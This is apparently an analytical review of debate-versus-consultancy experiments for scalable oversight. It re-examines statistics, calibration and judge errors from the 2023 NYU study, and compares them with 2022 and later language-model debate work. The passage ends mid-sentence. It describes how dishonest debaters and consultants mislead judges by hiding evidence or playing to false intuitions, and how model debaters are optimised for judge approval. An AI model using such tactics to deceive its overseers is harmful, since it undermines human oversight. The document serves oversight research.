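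The 0.05-point deduction for each extra round explains only part of the shortfall. Four rounds take off at most 0.20 points, so the average consultancy would have scored about −1.04 or worse without the deduction. The judges were right 74% of the time, but the scoring penalized confident mistakes heavily. A judge with that accuracy who always reports 92% confidence averages −1.04, whereas the same judge reporting 74% would average −0.83. The consultancy judges had learned something about the stories, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit to their scores.

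A few bad sessions can also shift this average. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores 5.64 points less than one who stays at 50%, which lowers the mean of 96 sessions by about 0.06. Four such verdicts would account for the gap between −1 and −1.24. The published table gives no margin of error for the scores, so the comparison with −1 is less certain than the two decimal places suggest.

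Debate judges averaged −0.89, only 0.11 points more than they would have scored by stopping at the start. That gain is about equal to the penalty for two rounds. Michael and colleagues measured what a judge learned as log₂ of the ratio of final to initial credence in the correct answer, so moving from 50% to certainty is worth one bit. Judges learned an average of 0.09 bits per round of debate, nearly twice the penalty of 0.05 per round, and 0.01 bits per round of consultancy, a fifth of the penalty.

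The researchers chose the penalty for each round, so whether debate was worth the judge's time depends partly on that choice. If the penalty had been 0.10 per round and judges had behaved the same way, the debates would also have averaged about −1. Debate ranks above consultancy whatever the penalty, because consultancies were both longer and less informative.

### Overconfidence above 90%

Judges are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Michael and colleagues grouped verdicts by stated confidence into bands ten percentage points wide. They took the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each band, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. For example, a band of 20 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and only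 16 correct would have a gap of 15 points.

By this measure, final verdicts were off by 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Some of each figure is noise, because the share of correct verdicts in a small band will differ from the true rate by chance. If verdicts were spread evenly over the five bands from 50% to 100%, perfectly calibrated judges would still show an error of about 0.06 over the 154 debates and 0.07 over the 96 consultancies. The noise would be smaller if verdicts bunched near 100%. Debate's advantage is probably real, but the 0.06 difference slightly overstates it.

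The researchers also plotted the credences judges entered on every turn to get more data in each confidence band. Below 90% confidence, judges of human debates were right more often than they claimed, while judges of human consultancies were right less often. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in both.

Overconfidence matters most in verdicts that a supervisor would act on. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, so they were wrong more than twice as often as their confidence implied. Flawed questions explain part of this gap, and a judge who cannot spot them should rarely be much more than 92% confident.

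The overconfidence lowered judges' scores substantially. A judge who reports 99% confidence and is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average before any deduction for length, while one who is right equally often but reports 88% scores −0.53. The 0.28 difference is larger than the penalty for five further rounds. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that good calibration remains difficult at the top of the scale.

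### Two judges who made no mistakes

Judges differed a lot in skill. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. In the forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors identified the best two as Michael and themselves.

The published percentages fit 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates, or 84% (a reconstruction explained below). Without the 36 debates that the two authors judged, the figure falls to 94 of 118, or 80%. How much the gap between debate and consultancy would shrink depends on the same two people's results in consultancies, where Michael says they did comparatively worse.

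The two authors judged blind like everyone else, but they had helped design the procedure and spent months thinking about how debates go wrong, so they were better prepared than most judges would be. The co-author took the perfect record as a sign that more careful judges could raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%. That may be right, but picking out the best two judges after the fact always overstates their skill to some extent, and the results of two researchers judging their own experiment are weak evidence of what training could do for others.

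### How firm is the 10-point gap?

Michael and colleagues report that the difference between 84% and 74% is statistically significant (p = 0.04). They publish percentages, not counts, but the counts can be worked out from their breakdown of the wrong verdicts. Its percentages, such as 46% and 21% for debates and 52% and 24% for consultancies, fit 24 wrong verdicts in debates (11/24 and 5/24) and 25 in consultancies (13/25 and 6/25). The judges were therefore right in about 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies.

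From these counts, the difference is 0.844 − 0.740 ≈ 0.105, with a standard error of

√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) ≈ 0.053.

The best single estimate of the benefit from debate is about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) from almost zero to 21 points. The data fit a large benefit about as well as a negligible one.

The standard test for comparing two proportions gives p = 0.043 on the reconstructed counts, which matches the published figure. A more cautious version, which corrects for counts being whole numbers, gives about 0.06. With one more correct consultancy, 72 instead of 71, the standard test would give p = 0.07, and the difference would no longer be significant.

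The main results list 154 debates, while an appendix table lists 155. If the judge got the extra debate right, p would be 0.04, and if the judge got it wrong, p would be just under 0.06. Those p-values are almost equally strong evidence for the effect, so the word "significant" should carry little weight here.

### Changing people and repeated questions

The test assumes that every session is an independent draw from the same pool of questions, debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not. They developed the consultancy baseline in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. Participants joined and left between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others. The researchers attribute this to limits on engineering time, people's availability and their own foresight.

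The timing could have biased the comparison in either direction. Some debates took place in the first months, when participants were new to the platform, which would make debate look worse. By the summer, the same people were experienced at judging debates but still learning how to question a consultant, which would make consultancy look worse. Randomly assigning sessions to the two procedures over the same weeks would have removed both problems.

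The sessions also overlapped in content because the researchers asked several questions about each story and sometimes ran more than one session on a question. Based on their averages, the debates covered about 107 different questions from 54 stories, and the consultancies covered about 61 questions from 51 stories. If some stories were much easier to judge than others, the sample would contain less independent information than 250 sessions suggest.

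To check whether the story or question largely decided if the judge succeeded, Michael and colleagues compared the variance in outcomes within each story or question with the overall variance. If the story mattered that much, sessions about the same story would tend to end alike, and the variance within stories would be clearly lower. It was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall for human debates, and 0.19 and 0.20 for human consultancies. The results for questions were similar. The check found no sign of such an effect, but it could easily have missed one because there were fewer than two consultancies per story on average.

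As a second check, the researchers accounted for the changing set of judges with a mixed-effects logistic model. It predicts the log-odds of a correct verdict from the type of session, and lets each judge's skill vary both overall and by type of session. The estimated log-odds were 1.8 for human debates and 0.7 lower for human consultancies, so a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debates and 75% in consultancies. The difference was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

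The two authors' perfect record is less of a concern because the model still shows a gap of about 11 points after attributing some of that record to the judges themselves. But the model adjusts only for who judged, not for who argued, which story they argued about or when the session took place. A few strong or weak consultants could have noticeably shifted the results of 96 sessions.

### Positive result or near miss?

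A commenter on habryka's forum post called the paper "a de-facto negative result", objecting first to its statistics. Among the four kinds of session, counting those with GPT-4, only one pair differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04), and the commenter could not see whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. Four kinds of session form six pairs, so a common correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.008. The difference in accuracy would not be significant at that threshold, but the difference in rounds easily would be.

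The second complaint was that the effect was too small. The commenter was not enthusiastic about debate but had still expected a bigger effect, and accepted that the study had clearly shown that human debates finished sooner and that GPT-4 argued worse than people. The commenter also suspected that academic incentives would lead researchers to present any result as promising. Another reader pointed out that members of the same group had put "does not help" and "doesn't help" in the titles of their two 2022 papers.

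Michael answered the statistical point by saying that the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was the study's primary endpoint. The researchers had expected a clear difference because they thought the results of the two procedures would diverge as the experts became more skilled. Michael confirmed that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons and said he wished they had more data.

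This is a good answer if the researchers chose that comparison in advance, since a single planned test needs no correction. The timeline only partly supports this. The researchers added consultancy to the experiment in June, so they could have fixed their prediction before seeing any of the main consultancy results, but only after seeing many of the debates. They also collected as much data as they could, with no target number, so the results could have influenced when they stopped, though there is no evidence of this.

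Michael argued that the experiment limited how much debate could help. The experts' only advantage was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read, and Michael expects the benefit of debate to grow with the gap in expertise. Widening the gap was impractical because each new question needed a judge who knew nothing about the story. Michael also considered consultancy a fairly strong baseline when the judge was patient and skilled, and therefore preferred to interpret the result as a trade-off between accuracy and length rather than a comparison of accuracy alone.

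The small knowledge gap could reasonably explain the modest effect, but this explanation assumes what the experiment was meant to find out. A larger gap would give debaters more knowledge to share and dishonest debaters more to hide, and these 250 sessions cannot show which would matter more. The explanation based on length has better support, though mainly from differences in rounds and quotes, since the total amount of text barely differed.

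Later evidence supports the accuracy of debate more than its advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between language models, compared with 60% for people with no help. This suggests that the 84% accuracy was not due to chance, but the comparison doesn't show how well the same people would have done with a single adviser.

The commenter's label is also too strong, because a null result from a study this small is only weak evidence that there is no effect. If the true accuracies were exactly 84% and 74%, an experiment with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would reach p < 0.05 slightly less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would have needed about 256 sessions of each kind. At roughly two hours of people's time per debate, the debates alone would have taken more than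 500 hours.

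## Where the judges went wrong

Judges reached the wrong verdict in about one in six human debates and one in four human consultancies. Michael and colleagues reviewed these sessions to find out why, because as AI systems improve, mistakes that a better liar would cause more often are more worrying than mistakes that a better debater would avoid.

### How the researchers labelled the mistakes

Four of the authors, Jackson Petty, Mahdi, Michael and Rein, did the labelling by hand. They had 15 labels for what might have gone wrong and could attach several to the same session. They also had forms filled in after each session, on which judges explained why they had been right or wrong and debaters rated how well each side had used the evidence.

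The paper reports only percentages, so the counts in this table are reconstructed from the 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies worked out earlier. The table leaves out six of the less common labels.

| What went wrong | Wrong debates (24) | Wrong consultancies (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert did not present important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
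| Dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question had a false premise or a plainly wrong answer | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge changed sides and stopped immediately | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | does not apply | 13 (52%) |

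The debates that judges got wrong had an average of 2.4 of the 15 labels, and the consultancies they got wrong had 1.7. Each label therefore marks a fault that contributed to the verdict, but removing that fault might not have changed the verdict.

These counts support only rough conclusions. Relabelling one session changes a percentage by about 4 points, and the 95% margin of error on both 46% and 52% is about 20 points either way. The labels also depend on judgement. All four labellers had taken part as debaters and judges, and they knew the marked answers. It is easy to find a quote that the honest debater should have used when the story is open and the answer is known. The paper does not report agreement between labellers.

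### Evidence that never reached the judge

Honest experts' poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in 7% of debates (11 of 154) and about 10% of consultancies with an honest consultant (5 of 48). The first row makes it look as if honest experts used evidence worse in debates than in consultancies because every debate had an honest expert, while only about half of the consultancies did. Dishonest consultants won about 19 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, so only about six of the 25 had an honest consultant, and five of those six have this label.

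The main difference between consultancy and debate is in the last row. When a dishonest consultant leaves out a quote, there is no opponent to supply it. That row's label could not apply to debates, where an honest debater can always show the evidence but sometimes fails to.

When the two kinds of missing evidence are combined, important evidence failed to reach the judge in 11 wrong debates (7% of all debates) and 18 wrong consultancies (19% of all consultancies). That 12-point difference is about as large as the gap in accuracy between the two procedures. Because the labels overlap, this does not prove that missing evidence caused the gap, but no other fault in the table differs nearly as much between the two procedures.

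Language models acting as judges make similar mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) divided their errors into accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. In 14 of the 20 settings, at least 70% of the errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. The share in the 2023 human consultancies was about 76% (19 of 25). When only one side argued, the model judges tended to accept a plausible story. When nobody argued, they tried to check the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a correct one because they had worked out a false rule.

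### Would more skill help?

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, the labels suggest that honest debaters' mistakes "should go away with increased skill", while consultants' concealment should get worse. If so, debate would improve relative to consultancy as AI systems became more capable.

The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. If honest debaters had used their evidence perfectly and all 11 verdicts had changed as a result, judges would have been right in 141 of 154 debates, or 92%. But dishonest debaters would presumably improve too, and winning 11 of the 130 debates they lost, about 8%, would cancel the gain. Michael and colleagues accept in the body of the paper that dishonest debaters would also improve, and they call for more experiments.

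The labels cannot show whether honest debaters made more mistakes than dishonest ones, because the researchers labeled only wrong verdicts. A dishonest debater who misses a good argument usually loses, which makes the verdict correct, so the mistake goes unlabeled. The list of labels includes a group for honest debaters' errors but none for dishonest debaters' errors.

Judges might have got some of their 130 correct verdicts wrong if the dishonest debater had argued better. The researchers picked five human debates at random for the appendix, and in one of them the dishonest debater gave up and asked for the judge's vote as a favour. A more determined opponent might have won that debate. Another of the five, about the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, was probably hopeless for any liar. The question was what gave a woman called Starre the right to claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted her saying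 that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater insisted that her grandfather had bought it for her, but offered no quote that showed a purchase. To estimate how many correct verdicts depended on a weak opponent, somebody would have to invent a better lie for each debate and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

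Some of the faults in the debates that judges got wrong should also become more common as debaters improve. In seven of these debates, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and in two, rhetoric and style swayed the judge. Better debaters would presumably be more effective at both.

The prediction about consultancy has stronger support, from an argument that does not depend on the labels. Judges rejected about 29 of the 48 dishonest consultants but only about six of the honest ones. If both kinds became more persuasive, the honest ones could gain at most about six verdicts, while the dishonest ones could gain as many as 29.

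Michael reports that accuracy rose with debaters' skill in two later studies with language models, while *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* found no strong effect of skill and a clear loss of accuracy when one debater was stronger than the other.

### Stopping too soon

In eight of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge either ended the debate after the opening statements or changed sides and ended it immediately. Michael and colleagues consider this a serious problem for debate in particular, because neither side gets a chance to refute the other's latest claims. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both cases, or rewarding correct verdicts more.

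One judge ended a debate about *The Avenger* after the opening statements, with 70% on the wrong answer. The story opens with the narrator, Robert, killing a man named Peter, then goes back in time to explain why. The question was what readers understand about the opening scene by the end, and the answer marked correct was that Robert, though logical, is at odds with himself. The honest debater quoted a line from the opening scene in which a tear runs down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater argued that Robert's cold logic had won completely, and quoted a speech in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic". The judge's reason for stopping was that there was "likely to be no follow up".

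The dishonest debater had explained that the story jumps back in time after the killing. With one more turn, the honest debater could have made the obvious reply that Robert therefore gave the speech about logic before he shed the tear.

Under the scoring rule, a judge who was only 70% sure already had good reason to continue, so larger rewards might help less than a compulsory round.

If an extra round had corrected all eight verdicts, judges would have been right in 138 of 154 debates, or 90%. Correcting half of them would have made it 87%. Nobody has tested requiring an extra round, which could also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. In a randomly chosen debate about *The Five Hells of Orion*, the judge put 99% on one answer after the opening statements, stopped and was right. How much early stopping harms accuracy depends on how many one-round debates ended this way, which the paper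 does not report. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) put the study's data in NYU's public archive, so other researchers could count these debates.

In one published debate, a judge changed sides, asked for another round and ended up further from the truth. The debate was about *Stalemate in Space*, in which a woman named Evelyn uses false memories to deceive Perat, a telepathic official. The answer marked correct was that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him. The dishonest debater claimed that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father. The honest debater replied that another woman had fired the gun while Evelyn watched. Michael and colleagues describe this reply as a deliberate lie, which the rules did not forbid.

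The judge was 75% sure of the correct answer after the second round. The dishonest debater then argued that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony where the shooting took place, and the judge moved to 67% on the wrong answer. The judge continued, as the proposed rule would have required. The honest debater kept up the story about the other woman without showing that she was on the balcony, and the judge put 99% on the wrong answer. The extra round gave the dishonest debater time to expose a lie the honest debater had told, so a compulsory round helps only if the honest side has something true and useful to add.

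### More careful judges

More attentive judges might also have avoided the nine verdicts in which the judge missed a clear argument and the four in which the judge misread the question. Michael and colleagues propose more training for judges, and perhaps a better interface or help from AI.

The main evidence that training would prevent these mistakes is that two of the authors judged 36 human debates without an error. Luck alone probably doesn't explain this, because a judge who is right 84% of the time would get 36 in a row only about once in 500 attempts. But the other judges also had feedback after every debate and regular group sessions, and they still made these mistakes. The study did not compare trained with untrained judges.

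The two judges' record suggests that a good judge can make up for a weak debater, since the judge can ask for missing passages. If honest debaters' poor use of evidence had contributed to errors as often in these 36 debates as in the rest of the sample, the two judges would have made about three such errors.

Carelessness did not always lead to a wrong verdict. The judge in the debate about *The Cool War* at first favoured the wrong answer after overlooking the honest debater's evidence about the arms. That judge eventually reached the right verdict, so the analysis does not include the mistake. To measure how much inattention reduces accuracy, the researchers would have had to label a sample of correct verdicts too.

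### When the question was at fault

The labellers blamed the question itself for the judge's error in three debates and one consultancy. A bad question doesn't always lead to an error. In the debate about *Rx*, both answers were wrong, but the judge still picked the one marked correct.

The debate about *Jupiter's Joke* shows how a doubtful answer can contribute to an error. The question was what the title means, and the marked answer was that the scorpion-like creatures turn out to be less dangerous than people thought. But the debaters' text ends as the creatures' queen screams and thrashes about, and the honest debater admitted that the story never really discusses a joke. The judge complained that neither side could prove there was one. The honest debater's misreading about the emeralds then decided the verdict, but the judge might still have chosen the marked answer if the question had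 been clearer.

The labels also conflict with the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. If that estimate were right, flawed questions alone should have caused about 12 wrong verdicts in 154 debates. The labellers found three, or at most six counting debates that depended on slight differences in meaning or on an answer the text only implies. Perhaps they blamed judges and debaters for verdicts that were a matter of chance because the question was disputable.

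The perfect records, however, suggest that a ceiling of 92.5% is too low. With that ceiling, even a flawless judge would have only a 6% chance of getting 36 debates in a row right. If only three of the 154 questions were impossible to get right, the ceiling would be about 98% and that chance would be about 49%. Judges of human debates would then have fallen 14 points short of the ceiling instead of 8.5.

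## Why written arguments failed and live debate helped

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that arguments did not help judges, while Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did. Both findings can be true because the two teams compared debate with different baselines.

### Two baselines

In the 2022 studies, judges in the main baseline had the story and the quotes that both writers had picked from it. The other judges also had the writers' arguments, so the comparison measured what the arguments added to the quotes. In 2023, the baseline was consultancy, in which judges heard from a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer. That comparison measured what a second expert added, which included quotes as well as arguments.

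In 2022, even the judges who saw no arguments had quotes from a writer defending the correct answer, so the baseline already included much of what debate judges gained in 2023. A dishonest consultant, by contrast, can leave out the line that matters. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts of 2023 and found that the clearest difference between debate and consultancy was how often important evidence failed to reach the judge. If debate helps mainly by getting that evidence to the judge, the 2022 comparison could not have shown the benefit, because both groups of judges already had the evidence.

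Each team might have reached the other's conclusion with the other's baseline. Parrish and colleagues might have reported a success if they had compared a pair of arguments with a single argument for a randomly chosen answer. Michael and colleagues might have found that the speeches added nothing if they had shown some judges only the quotes. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing their accuracy figures with those of 2022, because the judges had different access to the story and the teams chose their questions slightly differently, so the figures cannot settle this.

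### What else changed

The baseline was only one of many differences between the studies.

| | April 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Story and quotes, no arguments | Story and quotes, no arguments | One adviser, wrong half of the time |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgement | Only the quotes |
| Time to read the arguments | The same 90 seconds | The same five minutes | Unlimited |
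| Length of the exchange | One argument each | One argument and one rebuttal each | As long as the judge wanted, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Every round |
| Experts | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people as the experts |
| Feedback to judges | Right or wrong, after each question | Bonus earned, after each question | Right answer after each debate, plus group sessions |

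Michael and colleagues suspect that their result differed for three reasons. The first is that their debates had no fixed length. A writer in 2022 knew that the exchange would end after at most one rebuttal, whereas a debater in 2023 could always face another round. The researchers think this pressure may have discouraged lies, which would make the arguments more informative and give the judge more reason to trust them.

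They also think the judge's questions probably made the debates more useful. Their last reason is that hiding the story and giving judges unlimited reading time may together have made them pay more attention to the arguments, since a judge who cannot open the story has to rely on the debaters. Judges in 2022 may have paid little attention to the arguments because they had already learned so much by skimming the story that the arguments had little to add.

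They do not offer the debaters' skill or the feedback as reasons for the different result.

Some of this fits the April study better than the October one. Michael and colleagues say the April judges had 90 seconds with the story. The October judges had up to five minutes for each of two judgements, and the arguments still did not help them. The live debates were not much longer than the October ones, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with two. If length mattered, it was probably because the live debaters never knew which round would be the last.

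Feedback is also a weak explanation for the difference. The 2022 judges got feedback after each question, yet the arguments did not help them. Khan and colleagues gave their human judges no feedback after an initial training phase, and those judges were still right 88% of the time.

### Letting the judge ask questions

Khan and colleagues tested directly whether letting the judge ask questions helps. In their static debates, a person read a finished three-round transcript and chose an answer. In their interactive debates, the person could also comment or ask questions between rounds. Accuracy was identical in the two formats. The researchers found this surprising, since a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. When language models judged a larger set of 400 questions, interaction lowered their accuracy.

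The human result is less precise than "identical" implies. The test phase produced 953 judgements on 47 questions, divided among two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy, or about 240 judgements for each kind. The margin of error on the difference between static and interactive debate is therefore about 6 points either way. Judges' questions could have had a small benefit that went undetected, but a benefit large enough to explain most of the 10-point gap in 2023 is unlikely, at least for debates between models.

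Judges' questions may matter more when the debaters are people. In the 2023 pilots, debates went badly when the judge only read, but the debaters also decided when to stop and often stopped too soon. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, which prevents early stopping without the judge's help. The pilots changed both the judge's questioning and how debates ended, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

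Michael and colleagues add that the judges' questions make consultancy a stronger baseline. A consultancy judge who could not ask for missing passages would have had little protection against a dishonest consultant. The questions may therefore have raised accuracy in consultancy (74%) as much as in debate (84%), or more.

### Adding rounds

Two teams varied the number of debate rounds, using language models as judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

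Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their model judges did best after one or two. With more rounds, the weaker judges became much less accurate, while the strongest, GPT-4-Turbo (a later version of GPT-4), stayed about as accurate. Khan and colleagues suspect that honest debaters often failed to find the best quotes, so longer debates gave the dishonest side more chances to persuade the judge. Consultancy improved with more rounds because dishonest consultants became less convincing under continued questioning. If people behave the same way, the open-ended format of 2023 would have narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy rather than created it.

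There are two reasons to think extra rounds of debate might still help human judges. Models were poor at answering each other, so an extra round between them may have contained little worth reading. Some human judges also wanted more debate. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the pilot phase of Khan and colleagues' study, none usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. The survey recorded judges' preferences but didn't test whether extra rounds would have made them more accurate.

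These experiments also did not test the main argument for open-ended debate, because the number of rounds was always fixed in advance. A debater who knows when the debate will end can save a misleading claim for the last speech, when nobody can answer it. Michael and colleagues' debaters could never be sure that a speech was their last. Testing whether that uncertainty keeps debaters honest would require comparing debates of the same length in which some debaters know when the debate will end and others do not.

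### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues also ran the comparison closest to the missing one, again with a model as judge. In their debates and consultancies on hidden stories, the experts could use only quotes, only their own words, or both. The judge did worst with only the experts' words, because a dishonest expert could lie more easily. It did best with only quotes, and much better than with both. Khan and colleagues concluded that prose of any kind helped the dishonest side, but they still used both quotes and prose in their main experiments because this is more natural for human readers.

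In the April 2022 study, people who could open the story did slightly worse with quotes and arguments than with quotes alone. Adding prose to the quotes also lowered accuracy in Khan and colleagues' test, where the judge could not open the story. That result weakens the idea that the 2022 arguments failed only because judges could skim the story.

Results from model judges may not hold for people, however. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotes that the software had marked as unverified. Their human judges were more accurate under every procedure. People may be better at ignoring misleading prose. Even so, 81% of the judges in the survey said they relied mostly on quotes.

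In the debate about *The Cool War*, a careful judge who read only the quotes, in story order, could probably have worked out from the invoice and the arrests that Pashkov framed the Cubans. But some of these quotes appeared only because the judge or the honest debater had asked the right question or noticed what was missing. Live debate may therefore be a good way to find the quotes, even if the judge needs little else from it.

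Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when no one refutes it. If they are right, the speeches contain information that the quotes do not, and a judge who sees only quotes should do worse than one who also reads the speeches. The 2023 study cannot test this because every judge who saw a quote also read what an expert said about it.

Parrish and colleagues came close to testing it with people. In the pilot for the October study, judges answered before they could open the story, some from the quotes alone and others from the quotes and the arguments. This matches the missing condition, except that the debate wasn't live. But the researchers reported how long judges took at this stage and not how often they were right.

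### What the later tests leave standing

These experiments make it less likely that the judge's questions, the feedback or the number of rounds explain the difference. Reading time was already an unlikely explanation, because Parrish and colleagues had found almost no difference between time limits of 60 and 120 seconds in the pilot for the April study. Argument length does not seem to matter much either. Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350 words, and human judges were right between 86% and 92% of the time in all of their pilot and main experiments with static debates between GPT-4 models. The 2022 arguments, at about 85 words, were therefore probably long enough.

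The debaters' skill remains a plausible explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated. In the 2023 sessions with GPT-4 as the expert, judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy, so hiding the story, letting the judge ask questions and leaving the length open were not enough to give debate an advantage. But GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy easier to judge, so these sessions don't isolate the effect of skill. They also don't show that the NYU debaters were better than the freelance writers of 2022, whose arguments the researchers had rated above 7 out of 10, because none of these studies had both groups argue under the same rules.

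The effect of hiding the story is also unclear, since none of these experiments changed only that. It must matter to some extent, because a judge with enough time to read the whole story wouldn't need debaters. Hiding the story may have made the arguments useful in 2023, or it may just have made judges depend on whatever evidence they received, with or without arguments.

The two designs used different baselines, which is the simplest explanation for their different results. The change of baseline would be enough to explain them if the speeches in the live debates added little to the quotes, but the 2023 study could not measure how much the speeches added.

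### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would hide the story from every judge and compare quotes alone, quotes with one round of arguments, and quotes with a live debate. The same people would judge in all three conditions, on different stories, because judges vary so much in skill. Unlike in 2023, the researchers would assign the conditions at random over the same weeks.

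The researchers would also have to decide where the quotes come from. If the experts chose new quotes in each condition, a difference in accuracy could come from the quotes or from the arguments. A cleaner design would hold a live debate first and reuse its quotes. One judge would take part in the debate. A second would see all of its quotes and the two opening statements, which resemble the April 2022 arguments because the debaters write them without seeing each other's. A third would see only the quotes.

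If all three judges did equally well, debate's value on these questions would come from finding evidence, and the 2022 result would hold for hidden stories too. If the second judge did better than the third, arguments would help once the story is hidden, and skimming would be a good explanation for the 2022 failure. If only the live judge did better, the improvement would come from the replies and questions. The second and third judges would still benefit from the live judge's questions, so the experiment would understate what a live judge contributes.

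The researchers could test the effect of hiding the story by adding two groups who can open it for five minutes. Both groups would see the same quotes, but only one would see the opening statements.

The main obstacle is sample size. If live debate gives 84% accuracy and quotes alone give 79%, researchers would need about 940 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than six times the 154 human debates in 2023. The researchers could save most of the work by reusing those debates. New judges could read either the full transcript of a debate or only its quotes, which average about 980 characters and take around a minute to read. Six readers per debate in each condition would give about 920 judgements per condition, although researchers would learn less from six opinions on one debate than from one opinion on each of six debates. This would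 show whether the speeches helped people who had the quotes, but it would not test live questioning.

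## Language models as debaters on the same hidden stories

Each human debate in 2023 took about two hours of people's time, which kept the samples small. Language models can produce thousands of debates about the same stories, and researchers can make the debaters stronger or weaker while keeping the judge and the questions the same. Such experiments could test whether judges do better as debaters improve and worse as consultants improve, as Michael and colleagues had predicted from the human errors.

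### GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment

In July 2023, Michael and colleagues added GPT-4 to their platform as an expert, using a version that could process a whole story at once. Human judges worked under the same rules as before. They were right in 78% of 87 debates between two copies of GPT-4 and in 80% of 76 consultancies, so adding a second debater made no visible difference.

GPT-4 made poor use of the story. In each round, the two GPT-4 debaters together showed the judge an average of 127 new characters of it, out of 500 allowed, while human debaters showed 362. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated an earlier quote, against 3% for people. Judges complained that they could not reliably get new quotes out of it. They rated how well the debaters answered each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5. The judges' scores averaged −1.20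 in these debates and −1.16 in the consultancies, both worse than the −1 they would have earned by staying at 50% and stopping immediately.

In the consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant was honest and 87% of the time when it was dishonest. With human consultants the order was reversed, at 88% for honest consultants and 60% for dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that when a consultant lies badly, or lets slip a good argument for the other answer under questioning, the judge can tell which side the consultant is on. An honest consultant who quotes little gives no such signal, so the judge's doubts remain.

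Human debaters were more convincing than GPT-4 on both sides, by 14 points when they defended the right answer and 27 points when they defended the wrong one.

GPT-4 lied too poorly for the comparison between debate and consultancy to be informative. If the expert cannot mislead the judge, an opponent has nothing to expose, and consultancy looks safer than it would with a better liar. GPT-4 also barely answered the other side's arguments in debates, which gave judges little help in deciding between them. Michael and colleagues thought that training for helpfulness and honesty might explain the poor lying, and they acknowledged that they had not worked hard on the prompts.

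They still saw a trend in the four results. With skilled people instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), as they had predicted. Each difference is only about one standard error. Even the combined shift, from a 2-point deficit for debate to a 10-point lead, would occur by chance about one time in seven if skill made no difference. People also differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

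Researchers still had to plan around models' reluctance to lie in 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The researchers required each copy to stick to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

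### Picking the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

Khan and colleagues from University College London, Anthropic and several other organisations, Bowman among them, tried to get existing models to debate better. Their debates had three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time. Each had 150 words per round, so a full transcript had at most 900 words. Consultants had 300 words per round, which gave their judges the same amount to read. As at NYU, software verified the quotes, and judges were told to trust no others.

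To strengthen the debaters, the researchers used best-of-N sampling. A model writes N versions of its argument (16 in the main experiments), and a second model, which cannot see the story, estimates how likely a judge would be to side with each one. The debater submits the version with the highest estimate. Because this procedure selects for the judge's approval and never uses the correct answer, it approximates training a debater to win that approval, but with less compute.

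The researchers also needed a measure of persuasiveness that made no use of the correct answers. Two debaters argued over the same questions twice, swapping sides, and the share of debates each one won was its win rate. Twenty debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, each played four opponents. From the results the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

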